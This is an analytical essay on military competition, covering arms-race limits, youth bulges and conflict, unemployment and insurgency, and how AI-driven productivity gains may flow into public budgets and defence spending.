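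In *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (2019), Jonathan Markowitz, Christopher Fariss and Blake McMahon argue that governments that live on rents from land or minerals gain more from conquest than those that earn their income from producing goods and services. They find that states dependent on territory invest more in the ability to project force abroad. This finding agrees with the evidence on oil near borders and suggests that growth based on manufacturing and services should reduce the demand for territory.

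But a state can lose interest in conquest and still spend heavily on its military. The United States earns most of its income from production and has the world's largest military budget, partly because it protects allies and trade routes. Rivals may also care more about status or security than about income. The commercial argument explains a decline in wars for territory better than it explains the size of military budgets.

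Alliances can reduce the need for military spending. Barnum and colleagues found that having a democratic ally lowers a state's military spending by three times as much as an earlier study had estimated. One reason may be that democracies tend to keep their promises to defend others, so their allies feel safe with smaller forces. The ally may still bear some of the expense, as in the complaint that European countries relied on American taxpayers. In Eloranta's data for 1870–1913, alliances had no consistent effect on spending, perhaps because many of the allies at that time were autocracies.

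### What has capped arms races

If both rivals would rather spend less, they can agree on a limit. Britain and Germany tried several times before 1914, most seriously when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in 1912. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, while Britain wanted Germany to accept a smaller fleet. Britain was already winning the race and saw little reason to make concessions, and Alfred von Tirpitz, the German naval minister, could block any agreement that reduced his programme.

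Even governments that want to disarm can safely do so only down to a certain level. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) calls this limit a "war constraint", below which one side would be tempted to attack. In the earlier example of deterrence, a treaty could cut both forces in half as long as neither state could rebuild quickly enough to gain a decisive lead. Agreements are therefore easier to keep when weapons take a long time to build and are hard to hide.

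Battleships had both qualities. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many ships, stop building most new battleships for ten years, and limit their total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The three largest navies had planned expensive fleets that their taxpayers did not want after the First World War. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. An American fleet would have had to fight far from home, so Japan could defend its waters with fewer ships.

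The limits on battleships held for over a decade, but the powers moved some of their competition to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. In 1930 they agreed to limit cruisers too, over strong objections from Japanese admirals. By then, many Japanese officers regarded the treaties as a humiliation and wanted freedom to act in China. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The treaty had worked while all the main powers preferred saving money to changing the balance of power, but nothing in it could stop a country that no longer had that preference.

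In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) explains that such defences would have threatened each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If one side could shoot down 100 missiles, the other would have reason to build at least 100 more. Limiting defences therefore removed a reason to build more missiles. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers such as North Korea.

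The other agreement, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides fitted several warheads to a missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads under the freeze. Satellite images could show how many missile silos there were, but not how many warheads were inside each missile. Later treaties allowed inspectors to visit bases and brought deep cuts. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although the end of the cold war was probably as important as the inspections. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026.

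None of these treaties limited military spending. Both governments were still observing the SALT limits, by then voluntarily, during most of the American build-up after 1978, but the United States could spend the money on ships, aircraft and other weapons the limits did not cover. A treaty is more likely to save money if it limits an expensive weapon that has no close substitute, and battleships came closer to fitting that description than nuclear missiles did.

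No comparable agreement limits today's navies. *The New Naval Arms Race* (Kembara, 2026) warns that countries are expanding their fleets without investing in ways to defuse crises, which deepens mistrust.

### The rivalries on the three measures

The British and German rows cover only new warships and their armaments. The American and Chinese amounts are relative to an output of 100 in the first year of each period.

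| Episode | Amount spent | Burden | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1898–1911 | £8.1 million to £17.6 million | Rose, but stayed below 1% | More than twice the original burden |
| Germany, 1898–1911 | £2.6 million to £11.7 million | Rose, but stayed below 1% | More than three times the original burden |
| United States, 1950–53 | 5 to about 17 | 5% to 14% | More than half |
| United States, 1979–86 | 4.5 to 7.3 | 4.5% to 6% | About 13% |
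| Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s | Rose | About 15% in the 1980s | Too uncertain to calculate |
| China, 1990–2024 | 2.4 to 29 | 2.4% to 1.7% | About 1.7% |

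## Young men, unemployment and war

Automation may leave some workers idle, and many writers have believed that idle young men make war more likely. The political scientist Samuel Huntington said in 2001 that the people who kill others are generally males between 16 and 30. He blamed violence in the Muslim world on the high birth rates of earlier decades rather than religion, and expected it to fade as birth rates fell. If he was right about young men, AI might lead to conflict by taking their jobs, even if no rival state had become more threatening.

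### Cheap recruits and blocked careers

A young man without a job or a career gives up little by joining a rebellion. A youth bulge (an unusually large share of young people in the adult population) increases the number of such men. It may also make each of them easier to recruit, because people in a large generation compete with one another for work and tend to earn less than people in a small one.

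Other researchers put more weight on grievance. A large generation enters schools and workplaces that had adjusted to a smaller one, and older people already hold the good positions. Young people who expected to do as well as their parents find that they cannot, and in an autocracy they have no peaceful way to change the government.

The two accounts often describe the same person, since a poor young man can be both cheap to recruit and angry. But they differ on the effects of schooling and democracy. If the cost of recruits matters more, education should reduce violence, because an educated man has more income to lose. If grievance matters more, universities that produce more graduates than the economy can employ may increase violence. Similarly, a harsh autocracy gives people more reason to rebel but less chance of escaping punishment.

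### Urdal's study of civil conflict

The best-known test is Urdal's *A Clash of Generations?* (2006), which covers internal armed conflicts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and terrorism and rioting between 1984 and 1995. A conflict counted if it killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. Urdal defined the youth bulge as the share of people aged 15 or over who were 15 to 24, and controlled for factors including development, democracy and earlier conflicts.

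Youth bulges were associated with more of all three kinds of violence. Urdal's 2012 paper for the United Nations found that each extra percentage point in the youth share raised the risk of an armed conflict breaking out by more than 4%. In 2000 the median youth share in developed countries was 15%, while 44 developing countries had shares of 35% or more. Urdal estimates that the risk at a 35% share is about 2.5 times the risk in a typical developed country, which is consistent with a 4.7% increase per point compounded over 20 points.

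These are relative risks, and the absolute risk can still be low. If a country with few young people had a 1% chance of a new conflict each year, an otherwise similar country with a 35% youth share would have a 2.5% chance. Urdal told the Population Reference Bureau (PRB) that youth bulges raised the risk of low-intensity conflict but not of full civil war.

The study gives some support to both explanations. The effect of youth bulges was strongest in the harshest autocracies and in the most democratic countries, which Urdal reads as a sign of stronger motives in autocracies and better opportunities in democracies. Economic decline, an expansion of higher education and rapid urban growth did not strengthen the link between youth bulges and armed conflict. The first two did strengthen the link with terrorism, but not with rioting. The study also found no critical level above which the danger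 suddenly grew, although Huntington had proposed one.

### Young people as a share of whom?

Two influential studies of civil war, one by James Fearon and David Laitin and the other by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, found no effect of youth bulges. Both measured youth bulges by dividing the number of young people by the whole population, including children. The table shows the effect of this choice using two invented countries.

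| Per 100 people | High birth rate | Birth rate has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 45 | 25 |
| Aged 15–24 | 20 | 20 |
| Aged 25 and over | 35 | 55 |
| Young as a share of all people | 20% | 20% |
| Young as a share of adults | 36% | 27% |

The countries appear to have the same youth bulge when the denominator includes children. When it includes only adults, the first country's youth bulge is much larger, and by Urdal's estimate its risk of conflict is roughly 50% higher. The adult-only measure fits the theory better because young people compete for jobs with older adults, not with children. The demographer Richard Cincotta, in *Article Review 126* (2019), calls including children a common mistake and says the two studies that did so badly set back the field.

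The choice of measure also determines which countries influence the result most. Urdal lists countries that look far more youthful when children are left out of the population total, including Afghanistan, Guatemala, Iraq, Nicaragua and Yemen. All five had civil wars, but there are many other explanations for those wars. The youth share of adults is the better measure, but a link that appears only with that measure is less secure than one that appears with both. In a Wilson Center report, Sarah Staveteig also attributes the mixed evidence to poor measurement. She proposes a third measure that compares the number of people aged 15 to 29 with the number aged 30 to 54, who hold most of the jobs that the young want.

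### Later tests

As in the research on oil, the more useful tests follow each country over time. *Age structure and political violence* (Weber, 2019) did this for 183 countries between 1996 and 2015. When the share of young people in a country fell, deaths from terrorism and other internal conflicts generally fell too. Comparing each country with itself rules out its permanent features as the explanation, but not other changes over the same twenty years.

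*Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict* used past droughts in sub-Saharan Africa to test whether having more young people causes conflict. Droughts affect how many people born in a given year reach adulthood, and rainfall two decades ago has no obvious connection with today's politics. A 1% increase in the number of people aged 15 to 19 raised the likelihood that a country was in conflict by 2.3 percentage points, while the sizes of the age groups just above and below had no effect. This effect cannot hold for large increases, because a 25% increase would then raise the likelihood by more than 50 percentage points. Droughts may also affect conflict by harming the health and schooling of the children who survive them.

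Other studies have narrowed the claim. Yair and Miodownik (2016), in *Youth bulge and civil war*, found that the youth share of the population helps explain non-ethnic civil wars but not ethnic ones. Urdal and Bo Malmberg compared 175 states between 1950 and 2007 and found a strong link between the youth share and conflict where the number of children was still growing fast, but none where birth rates had dropped sharply. Where birth rates have dropped, the large young generation has few children to support, which can help the economy. A study of 55 cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa found that cities with many young men did not generally have more riots or peaceful protests. Cincotta, long a leading advocate of the theory, concedes in New Security Beat that youthfulness predicts conflict less reliably than he first thought, partly because fighting spreads across borders and recurs where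 it has happened before.

Researchers still disagree about education. Bilal Barakat and Urdal found that large generations of young men were more dangerous where few of them had been to secondary school, and that rapid growth in secondary or higher education did not increase the danger. But according to swisspeace, a Swiss peace-research institute, Weber found that a large young population becomes a problem when education expands while the economy stagnates, because graduates then cannot find the work they expected. These findings are compatible if schooling usually reduces the danger but stops doing so when graduates cannot find jobs.

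### Surplus sons and surplus men

The German sociologist Gunnar Heinsohn went much further, arguing that wars come from families with several sons, because a society has a respected position for the first son and perhaps the second, but not for the third or fourth. In his view, these surplus sons are usually fed and educated, so they seek status rather than food through crime, revolution or conquest. He explained both Europe's overseas empires and modern civil wars this way.

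swisspeace objects that age structure cannot explain why one of two countries with similar populations is at war while the other is at peace. The potato is another difficulty for Heinsohn. It increased Europe's population, yet fighting became rarer in the places where it grew well. Urdal's estimates also give numbers a far smaller role, since even the youngest countries escape a new conflict in most years. A surplus of sons may make violence easier to organise, but Heinsohn's theory needs it to be the main cause.

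Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer wrote about the surplus of men in societies where parents prefer sons, including much of China and India. Sex-selective abortion and the neglect of girls leave fewer women than men, so some men never marry. Hudson and den Boer argued that these men, usually the poorest, are more prone to violence, and that a government might respond by becoming more authoritarian or by sending them to fight abroad.

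Urdal tested part of this theory using data from 27 Indian states for 1956 to 2002. Youth bulges raised the risk of armed conflict most in states with many more men than women, as the theory predicts. But a surplus of men made no difference to a broader count of violent political events, and riots between Hindus and Muslims depended more on urban inequality. These results concern violence inside India, and no comparable study tests whether governments start wars to get rid of unmarried men. China, which has one of the world's largest surpluses of men, has not fought a full-scale war since 1979.

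### Wars between states

For military competition, the important question is whether countries with young populations also fight other states. Brooks, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *The Demographic Transition Theory of War*, examined conflicts between 1960 and 2001 in which one state used force against another. They expected young countries to fight more because soldiers are plentiful and cheap there, young adults are easier to radicalise, and civil wars draw in outsiders.

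The risk of conflict peaked at a median age of about 20, then declined. According to the researchers' summary, *Why Old Societies are the Most Peaceful* (2019), it falls by about a quarter to a third from its peak once a country's median age passes 30, its life expectancy passes 75 and its birth rate drops below two children per woman. Cincotta notes that the peak was only about 4 conflicts per 1,000 yearly observations. A fall of that size would leave about 3 per 1,000.

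Brooks and colleagues looked at pairs of states and recorded the age structure of the younger one, so the 1991 war between the United States and Iraq is classified by Iraq's age structure. The result therefore indicates that two old countries rarely fight each other, but it is much weaker evidence on whether an old country will attack a young one. Cincotta adds that since the early 1970s countries have most often become stable democracies at a median age of about 29, which is almost exactly where the risk of war drops. The peace between older countries may therefore be due to democracy rather than ageing, or the peace between democracies may be due to ageing.

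### Ageing powers

Mark Haas, one of the co-authors, applies the argument to the great powers in *The Coming Pax Geriatrica* (2025). He reasons that ageing slows growth, commits budgets to pensions and health care, and shrinks the pool of recruits. East Asia will have 42% fewer people aged 18 to 23 in 2050 than in 2020. Between 2000 and 2021, Japan filled on average only 93% of its authorised military posts. Older people are also warier of war. American surveys found this from the early 1960s to the mid-2000s, a period long enough to suggest that the wariness comes with age and is not specific to one generation.

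Haas reports that once social welfare exceeds a quarter of a government's budget, the state becomes significantly less likely to start a militarized dispute. This threshold is hard to interpret because governments with large welfare budgets are mostly rich democracies with few territorial ambitions. Haas also reports that in states that began violent conflicts between 2012 and 2023, the share of people over 65 was, on average, half the global share. But most conflicts in those years took place inside countries, and an average over states gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine no more weight than a much smaller conflict.

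In a 2023 article for Japan Up Close, Andrew Oros, who studies East Asian security, cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence against a "demographic peace", the idea that ageing countries are less likely to fight. Russia was ageing when it attacked. China kept raising its military spending as its population began to shrink, and South Korea and Taiwan also spent more, although they had about half as many conscripts as two decades before. Oros argues in his later book, *Asia's Aging Security*, that rapid ageing does not necessarily dampen rivalry.

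Much of this disagreement arises because Haas's statistics cover who starts disputes, while most of Oros's examples concern military budgets. An ageing state may be reluctant to fight and still spend more on its military, especially if it has to pay recruits better or replace them with machines.

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that ageing, slowing powers turn aggressive because their leaders expect to be weaker later. According to IntelliNews' *Why global population collapse will keep the wars coming*, their examples are Germany in 1914 and Japan in the late 1930s. Both countries had young populations at the time, so the cases can illustrate fear of decline but not the effect of ageing. Germany's industry was also growing faster than Britain's before 1914.

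AI could undermine part of Haas's argument. If ageing states stay peaceful because slow growth leaves them unable to afford both pensions and weapons, a technology that restores growth would let them pay for both. Haas doubts that AI will restore growth, because Japan gained little from the computer boom of the 1990s, when its most productive age group was shrinking. That comparison assumes that AI will help workers, as computers did, but the age of the workforce would matter less if AI replaced them.

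### Is idleness the cause?

Nearly all these studies measure the number of young people, and it is only an assumption that the trouble comes from their having nothing to do. Two studies examined work more directly, and their results appear to conflict.

Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, ran an experiment with former fighters in Liberia who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The programme offered some of them farming training, counselling, and capital such as tools and supplies. Fourteen months after it ended, men who had accepted the offer were farming more, earning more from it and spending fewer hours on illegal work. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a neighbouring country's war. The men who cut back most on illegal and mercenary activities were those who had not received their capital and were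 expecting a cash payment instead. Training without capital seems to have achieved little.

Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009), in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, compared unemployment with attacks on government and allied forces in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. For Iraq they used military reports of 148,546 incidents and household surveys from 99 districts. Their main equation was

attacks per head = β × unemployment + district effect + period effect

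As in the potato study, the equation uses changes within each place over time, so β measures whether attacks rose when unemployment did. If idle men become insurgents, β should be positive. It was negative in all three countries, and the three results together make a positive link very unlikely. Attacks that killed civilians had no significant relationship with unemployment. Violence also destroys jobs, but this should have pushed β upwards, so it cannot explain the negative result.

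But unemployment did not necessarily make anyone more peaceful. Checkpoints and blast walls prevent attacks but also keep people from getting to work and goods from getting to market, which can cause unemployment. Poorer people may also accept less money to tell the army where insurgents are hiding. Berman and colleagues found both explanations consistent with their data but could not tell which was right.

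A hypothetical district with 100,000 young men shows how both studies can be correct. Suppose that 2% of men with jobs and 4% of men without them would join a rebellion, and that the rebels need 500 fighters. At 10% unemployment, 2,200 men would join, and at 20%, 2,400 would. Losing a job doubles a man's chance of joining, which is the kind of effect Blattman and Annan measured. But the rebels could find 500 fighters at either rate, so the number of attacks depends on other things, such as weapons, money and whether villagers inform on them.

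Unemployment probably matters more before a war, when a movement has to grow quickly, than in an insurgency that is already under way. The kind of income also matters. Berman and colleagues recount that in rural Colombia, violence fell when farm prices rose but increased in oil-producing areas when the oil price rose. Higher farm prices improve the pay from ordinary work, while a higher oil price mostly makes territory more valuable to control. A gain from AI that went mainly to the owners of data centres would be more like a rise in the oil price in this respect.

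### AI and young workers

The countries leading in AI do not have youth bulges. Oros (2023) reports in *The Rising Security Challenge of East Asia's "Dual Graying"* that median ages in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are already in the forties, with China close behind. The United States is younger than most rich countries but still old by world standards. If AI put a tenth of American or Chinese workers out of a job, the youth share would not change, so Urdal's estimates give no reason to expect more conflict.

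The losses could still fall mainly on the young. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer people instead of dismissing current staff, people looking for a first job will suffer most. Even a country without a youth bulge could then have many young people with poor prospects.

Weber's combination of more graduates and too few jobs is the closest match in the research, though not a very close one. Weber's graduates faced a stagnant economy, while AI may raise output and reduce hiring at the same time. Researchers on civil war usually treat economic growth as a sign that young people can find work, so their estimates could understate the risk if growth came without jobs. In the Liberian experiment, future income seemed to influence the men more than what they already had, so young people who expect never to have a career might react before unemployment has risen much. But a rich state has far more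 money for benefits and police than Liberia had, and nothing in these studies suggests that a shortage of office jobs alone could start a civil war in one.

Countries with young populations that sell labour abroad face a greater danger. Call centres, bookkeeping and clothing factories employ many people in their twenties, and foreign customers could use AI and robots instead. Urdal expected the demographic risk of conflict in sub-Saharan Africa to fall by as much as 40% by 2050 as birth rates dropped, but a shortage of work could offset some of that fall. Emigration has been an outlet for such countries, but fewer people could leave for work if richer countries needed fewer workers too. On this evidence, we would expect somewhat more low-level conflict inside these countries, mostly where few young men have finished secondary school, but we have little reason to expect them to attack their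 neighbours.

### Why this does not predict military budgets

These studies counted conflicts, attacks, or hours of illegal work. None measured how young or unemployed populations affected government military spending, and their counts can't be converted into the share of GDP or of productivity gains spent on the military.

It is unclear whether unemployment among young people raises or lowers military spending. Suppose an army pays 100,000 soldiers $40,000 each, or $4 billion in all. If unemployed young people will enlist for $30,000, the government can keep the same army for $3 billion, or hire 133,000 soldiers for the original $4 billion. Its spending does not rise in either case, although in the second its neighbours face a larger army. An ageing population raises the wage needed to attract recruits, and a government can respond by paying more or by employing fewer soldiers.

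A government that fears its unemployed may also spend the gains from AI on policing or welfare rather than the military. Haas reports that China quadrupled its spending on policing and domestic surveillance between 2007 and 2020, and that by 2020 this spending exceeded its military spending. Between 1990 and 2020, Japan raised its spending on employment support, poverty relief and similar programmes from 0.5% to 3.7% of GDP. Both kinds of spending compete with the armed forces for revenue, so domestic unrest could leave less money for military competition.

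## How gains from AI reach public budgets, and what already claims them

Governments can spend gains from AI on weapons only once those gains reach the treasury, where military spending competes with pensions, health care and interest on government debt. In the United States, these claims together already exceed tax revenue.

### How large the gain may be

Forecasts of AI's effect on annual growth range from an extra 0.1% over the next decade to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). At the low end, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, includes an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year from AI, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). At the high end, the former OpenAI researcher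 Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) translates this into world output growth of 15% in 2027 and 30% a year from 2028.

Most economists are much closer to the low end. The 69 leading economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected American output to grow by about 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance that by 2030 AI would outperform all software engineers and be able to run a company as well as a very good chief executive. Even in that case they expected growth of only about 3.5%, though their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

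| Forecast | Growth per year | Output after ten years at that rate, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | 1.8% | 120 |
| Surveyed economists | 2.5% | 128 |
| Surveyed economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 141 |
| Aschenbrenner's explosive case | 30% | 1,379 |

On the last path, spending just over 7% of GDP on the military would cost as much as the country's entire present output. The disagreement is largely about bottlenecks. Many of the economists pointed out that power stations, data centres and factories take years to build, and that firms are slow to reorganise around a new tool. Explosive growth requires AI and robots to remove those delays. The survey closed in February 2026 and AI has advanced quickly since, so 14% may be too low. But the economists already expected large advances in AI but only small gains in GDP, so faster technical progress alone would not settle the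 disagreement.

American productivity growth has accelerated, though it isn't clear that AI is the cause. Output per hour in American businesses rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026), compared with a little over 1% a year in the 2010s. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it has added only about one percentage point to annual growth.

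Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, and they have been buying a lot of it for AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) therefore also looks at total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together and has grown only modestly. A statistical model put the chance that the economy had entered a period of high growth at 57% using output per hour and 21% using total factor productivity. Run on data ending in 1997, the same model would have given no clear signal of the computer boom, which was already under way, so a weak signal now is poor evidence that no boom is coming.

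The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that industries that used AI more had faster productivity growth, but AI use accounted for only about 19% of the variation between industries. It accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s.

### Who receives the gain

Suppose an insurer uses AI to handle claims and saves $100. If the AI developer can charge $100, it gets the gain, but may have to pay much of it to the companies that make its chips. If insurers compete on price, customers get the gain as cheaper policies. The insurer's staff get it only if AI makes them more valuable and they can bargain for higher pay. No official statistic yet measures how much each group gets.

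The treasury would collect a different amount in each case. Higher wages bring in income tax and payroll tax. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, but a developer that is still losing money pays little, and a chip maker may owe its tax to another country. Cheaper insurance brings in little directly, because the United States has no national sales tax. Individual income taxes supply 52% of federal revenue and corporate taxes about 6%, according to *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026).

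Dynan and colleagues estimated the tax rate on extra capital income from AI in steps. New investments that only just cover their financing costs face a rate of about 10%. Larger profits, and profits from existing assets, pay the corporate tax and then a tax on the shareholders' gains, which they put at 9%:

combined rate = 1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.21) = 28%

They assumed an even split between the two kinds of income, which gives 19%, and reduced this to 15% to allow for tax evasion. By comparison, the average federal tax rate in 2022 was 20.6% for all households and 25.9% for the richest fifth.

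The even split matters a lot because, if a few AI companies dominated their markets, most of their profits would be of the larger kind, and the tax rate could approach 28% before evasion. The treasury would then lose little or no revenue from a shift towards profits. The usual claim that governments tax profits more lightly than wages is therefore safer for ordinary investment than for the profits people most often expect AI to create.

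### Why revenue can fall while output grows

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. It collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, or 24 in all. AI then raises output to 110 but lowers wages to 48, leaving 62 for owners. The government now collects 14.4 and 9.3, or 23.7. Output has grown by 10%, but revenue has fallen slightly. If wages had stayed at 60, revenue would have risen to 25.5.

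Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, take this to its limit. In their model, the most that a government can raise from taxing work is

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when capital receives a third of income, and under 10% when it receives nine-tenths. It approaches zero as capital's share approaches one.

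This is a limit on revenue as a share of output, and the amount could still grow. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 while the maximum share fell from 50% to 9.5%, the government could collect 95 instead of 50. It would then have more money for arms than before. Korinek and Lockwood note that wages might rise or fall in absolute terms.

Governments can also change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption, which reach spending from both wages and wealth. American federal, state and local taxes total about a quarter of GDP, and consumption is about two-thirds of income, so a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace them all. If AI systems later used much of the output for their own expansion, a government could tax their capital directly. The erosion of revenue is therefore partly a choice, but replacing a country's main taxes takes years, and voters who would lose from the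 change may oppose it.

Public spending may also grow with output. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the 27 EU countries, where governments pay for most health care and education. In their main scenario, AI raises output by 12%, but the deficit widens by nearly 1% of output. This happens because a larger share of income goes to profits, which EU countries tax less than wages, and because richer people want more public services, which keeps the cost of those services from falling relative to output. When the model instead holds public services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of output.

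Between those extremes, services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, while households would want 11.3%. The model has no separate item for the armed forces. But if a European government wanted to spend an AI gain of this size on weapons without borrowing or raising taxes, it would have to keep services growing more slowly than its voters wanted. This would be harder if foreign investors owned the new capital, because the deficit would then rise even with services held fixed.

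### Can AI balance the American budget?

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), by economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, models four scenarios: a broad rise in productivity, a version that disrupts the labour market, a version that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. An exceptionally large productivity gain could reduce the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. Bove values that improvement at $2.2 trillion, which must be a yearly amount because it is close to 5% of the GDP that the Congressional Budget Office projects for 2036.

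More than half of the budget gain could be offset. Longer lives would add up to 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, and about 6 million fewer people would be working. Income would shift from wages to profits. Faster growth would raise interest rates and add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt. The last offset is an AI arms race, which Harris and colleagues expect could add over $350 billion to defence spending across the decade. That averages about $35 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP, so even economists who allowed for an arms race expected it to take up only a small part of the budget.

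Dynan and colleagues looked 30 years ahead. Without extra growth from AI, CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP to 175%.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Extra output after 30 years | Who receives it | Debt relative to GDP, compared with CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16% | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower |
| 0.5 points | 16% | The richest fifth, as wages and profits | 49 points lower |
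| 1 point | 35% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

Doubling the growth rate does not reduce debt any further if all the income goes to capital. If the richest fifth received the same gain as a mix of wages and profits, debt would be 94 points lower. Adding large job losses to the scenario in the second row leaves debt about the same, but Dynan and colleagues did not count the extra benefits the unemployed would claim.

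Higher revenue relative to GDP explains only 2 of the 39 points in the first row. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after subtracting the effect of higher interest rates. The remaining 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, including pensions already being paid and national defence. Congress would have to let this spending fall relative to GDP, and it usually has not. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades. Dynan and colleagues therefore warn that part of the improvement may be illusory.

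Under more cautious growth estimates, governments would have even less to spend. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* calculates that AI would lower the 2035 deficit by only 0.3% of GDP if it made the economy 1.9% larger. It also cites a more optimistic estimate of 1.6% from Yale University's Budget Lab, which falls to 0.8% after allowing for losses in the labour market. An official quoted in The Financial Express' *What AI windfall?* expects the combined debt of OECD countries to be about 150% of output in 2036. An AI boom that raised employment would lower this to 140%, still far above today's 110%.

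### What already claims the revenue

CBO's projections of February 2026, which the House Budget Committee summarises, show how little of the American budget is free.

| Share of GDP | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.5% | 17.8% |
| Pensions, health care and other benefits set by law | 14.2% | 15.0% |
| Interest | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Defence | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Other annual programmes | 3.1% | 2.4% |
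| Deficit | 5.8% | 6.7% |

The defence row covers only the money that Congress votes each year, so its figure is lower than the 3.4% for 2024 given earlier. Interest will grow from 19% of revenue to 26%, and by 2036 it will cost almost twice as much as defence. Lenders have the firmest claim, because a government that fails to pay them cannot easily borrow for anything else. The elderly come next, through Social Security, the public pension system, and Medicare, which pays for older people's health care. Social Security's trust fund runs out in 2032 and Medicare's a year later. Payroll taxes would then cover only part of the promised benefits, and Congress would have to find more money or allow cuts.

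The projected fall in defence spending as a share of output comes mostly from a CBO assumption, not a decision by Congress. CBO assumes that annually funded programmes grow with prices for ten years, whatever happens to output. If output rises from 100 in 2026 to 120 in 2036, defence spending rises from 2.8 to 2.9, and the military receives about 0.4% of the gain. Keeping defence at 2.8% of output would make its 2036 budget about a sixth larger, and would cost nearly $190 billion a year.

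### If AI adds 10% to output

In the scenarios of Dynan and colleagues, a 10% addition to GDP takes one to two decades. For simplicity, suppose it arrived at once. American output is about $32 trillion, so the gain would be about $3.2 trillion. The table sets output before the gain at 100 and uses the tax rates given above. The fourth column keeps military spending at 2.8% of GDP, and the fifth keeps all non-interest spending, including military spending, at its present 20% of GDP.

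| Who receives the gain of 10 | Tax rate | New revenue | Extra for the military | Extra for all programmes | Revenue left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion | 20.6% | 2.1 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| The richest fifth | 25.9% | 2.6 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Capital owners only | 15% | 1.5 | 0.28 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

If military spending stays at 2.8% of GDP, the military receives 2.8% of the gain, or about $90 billion a year. That is between a ninth and a fifth of the new revenue, which ranges from $480 billion to $830 billion. If every other programme also kept pace with GDP, almost none of the new revenue would be left in the first case, and the deficit would widen in the third. The new revenue would not close the existing deficit of 5.8% of GDP in any of the three cases, even if the government spent none of it.

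If Congress keeps treating a fixed share of GDP as normal for defense, the military budget can therefore grow a good deal as AI increases GDP, even if defense doesn't become a higher priority. A larger share would require cuts elsewhere, higher taxes or borrowing.

### The rearmament of 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently chosen to borrow. SIPRI put world military spending at about $2.7 trillion in 2024, up 9.4% from 2023 after inflation, the steepest rise since at least the end of the cold war. The United States accounts for about a third of the world total, and its spending passed $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to *Pete Hegseth’s $1.5 trillion Pentagon budget request is DOA* (Rogelberg, 2026). The world total is now probably near $3 trillion.

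EU countries spent €418 billion on defence in 2025, or 2.2% of GDP, and the Council of the European Union projects €454 billion, or 2.4%, for 2026. The asset manager Carlyle expects rearmament in the seven largest rich democracies to reach 3.8% of GDP, "or roughly $8 trillion". That sum must cover several years, since 3.8% of their annual GDP is about $2 trillion.

At their 2025 summit, all NATO members except Spain agreed to raise defence-related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this partly to American pressure. Of the 5%, 3.5% is for the armed forces and the rest is for related purposes such as infrastructure. Because the pledge is set as a share of GDP, it promises the military part of any future growth. If a typical European ally raised military spending from 2.2% to 3.5% of GDP while its output grew by 15%, the increase would take about 12% of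 the added output. If AI raised that growth to 25%, the military's share of the added output would fall to about 9%, but its budget would be larger.

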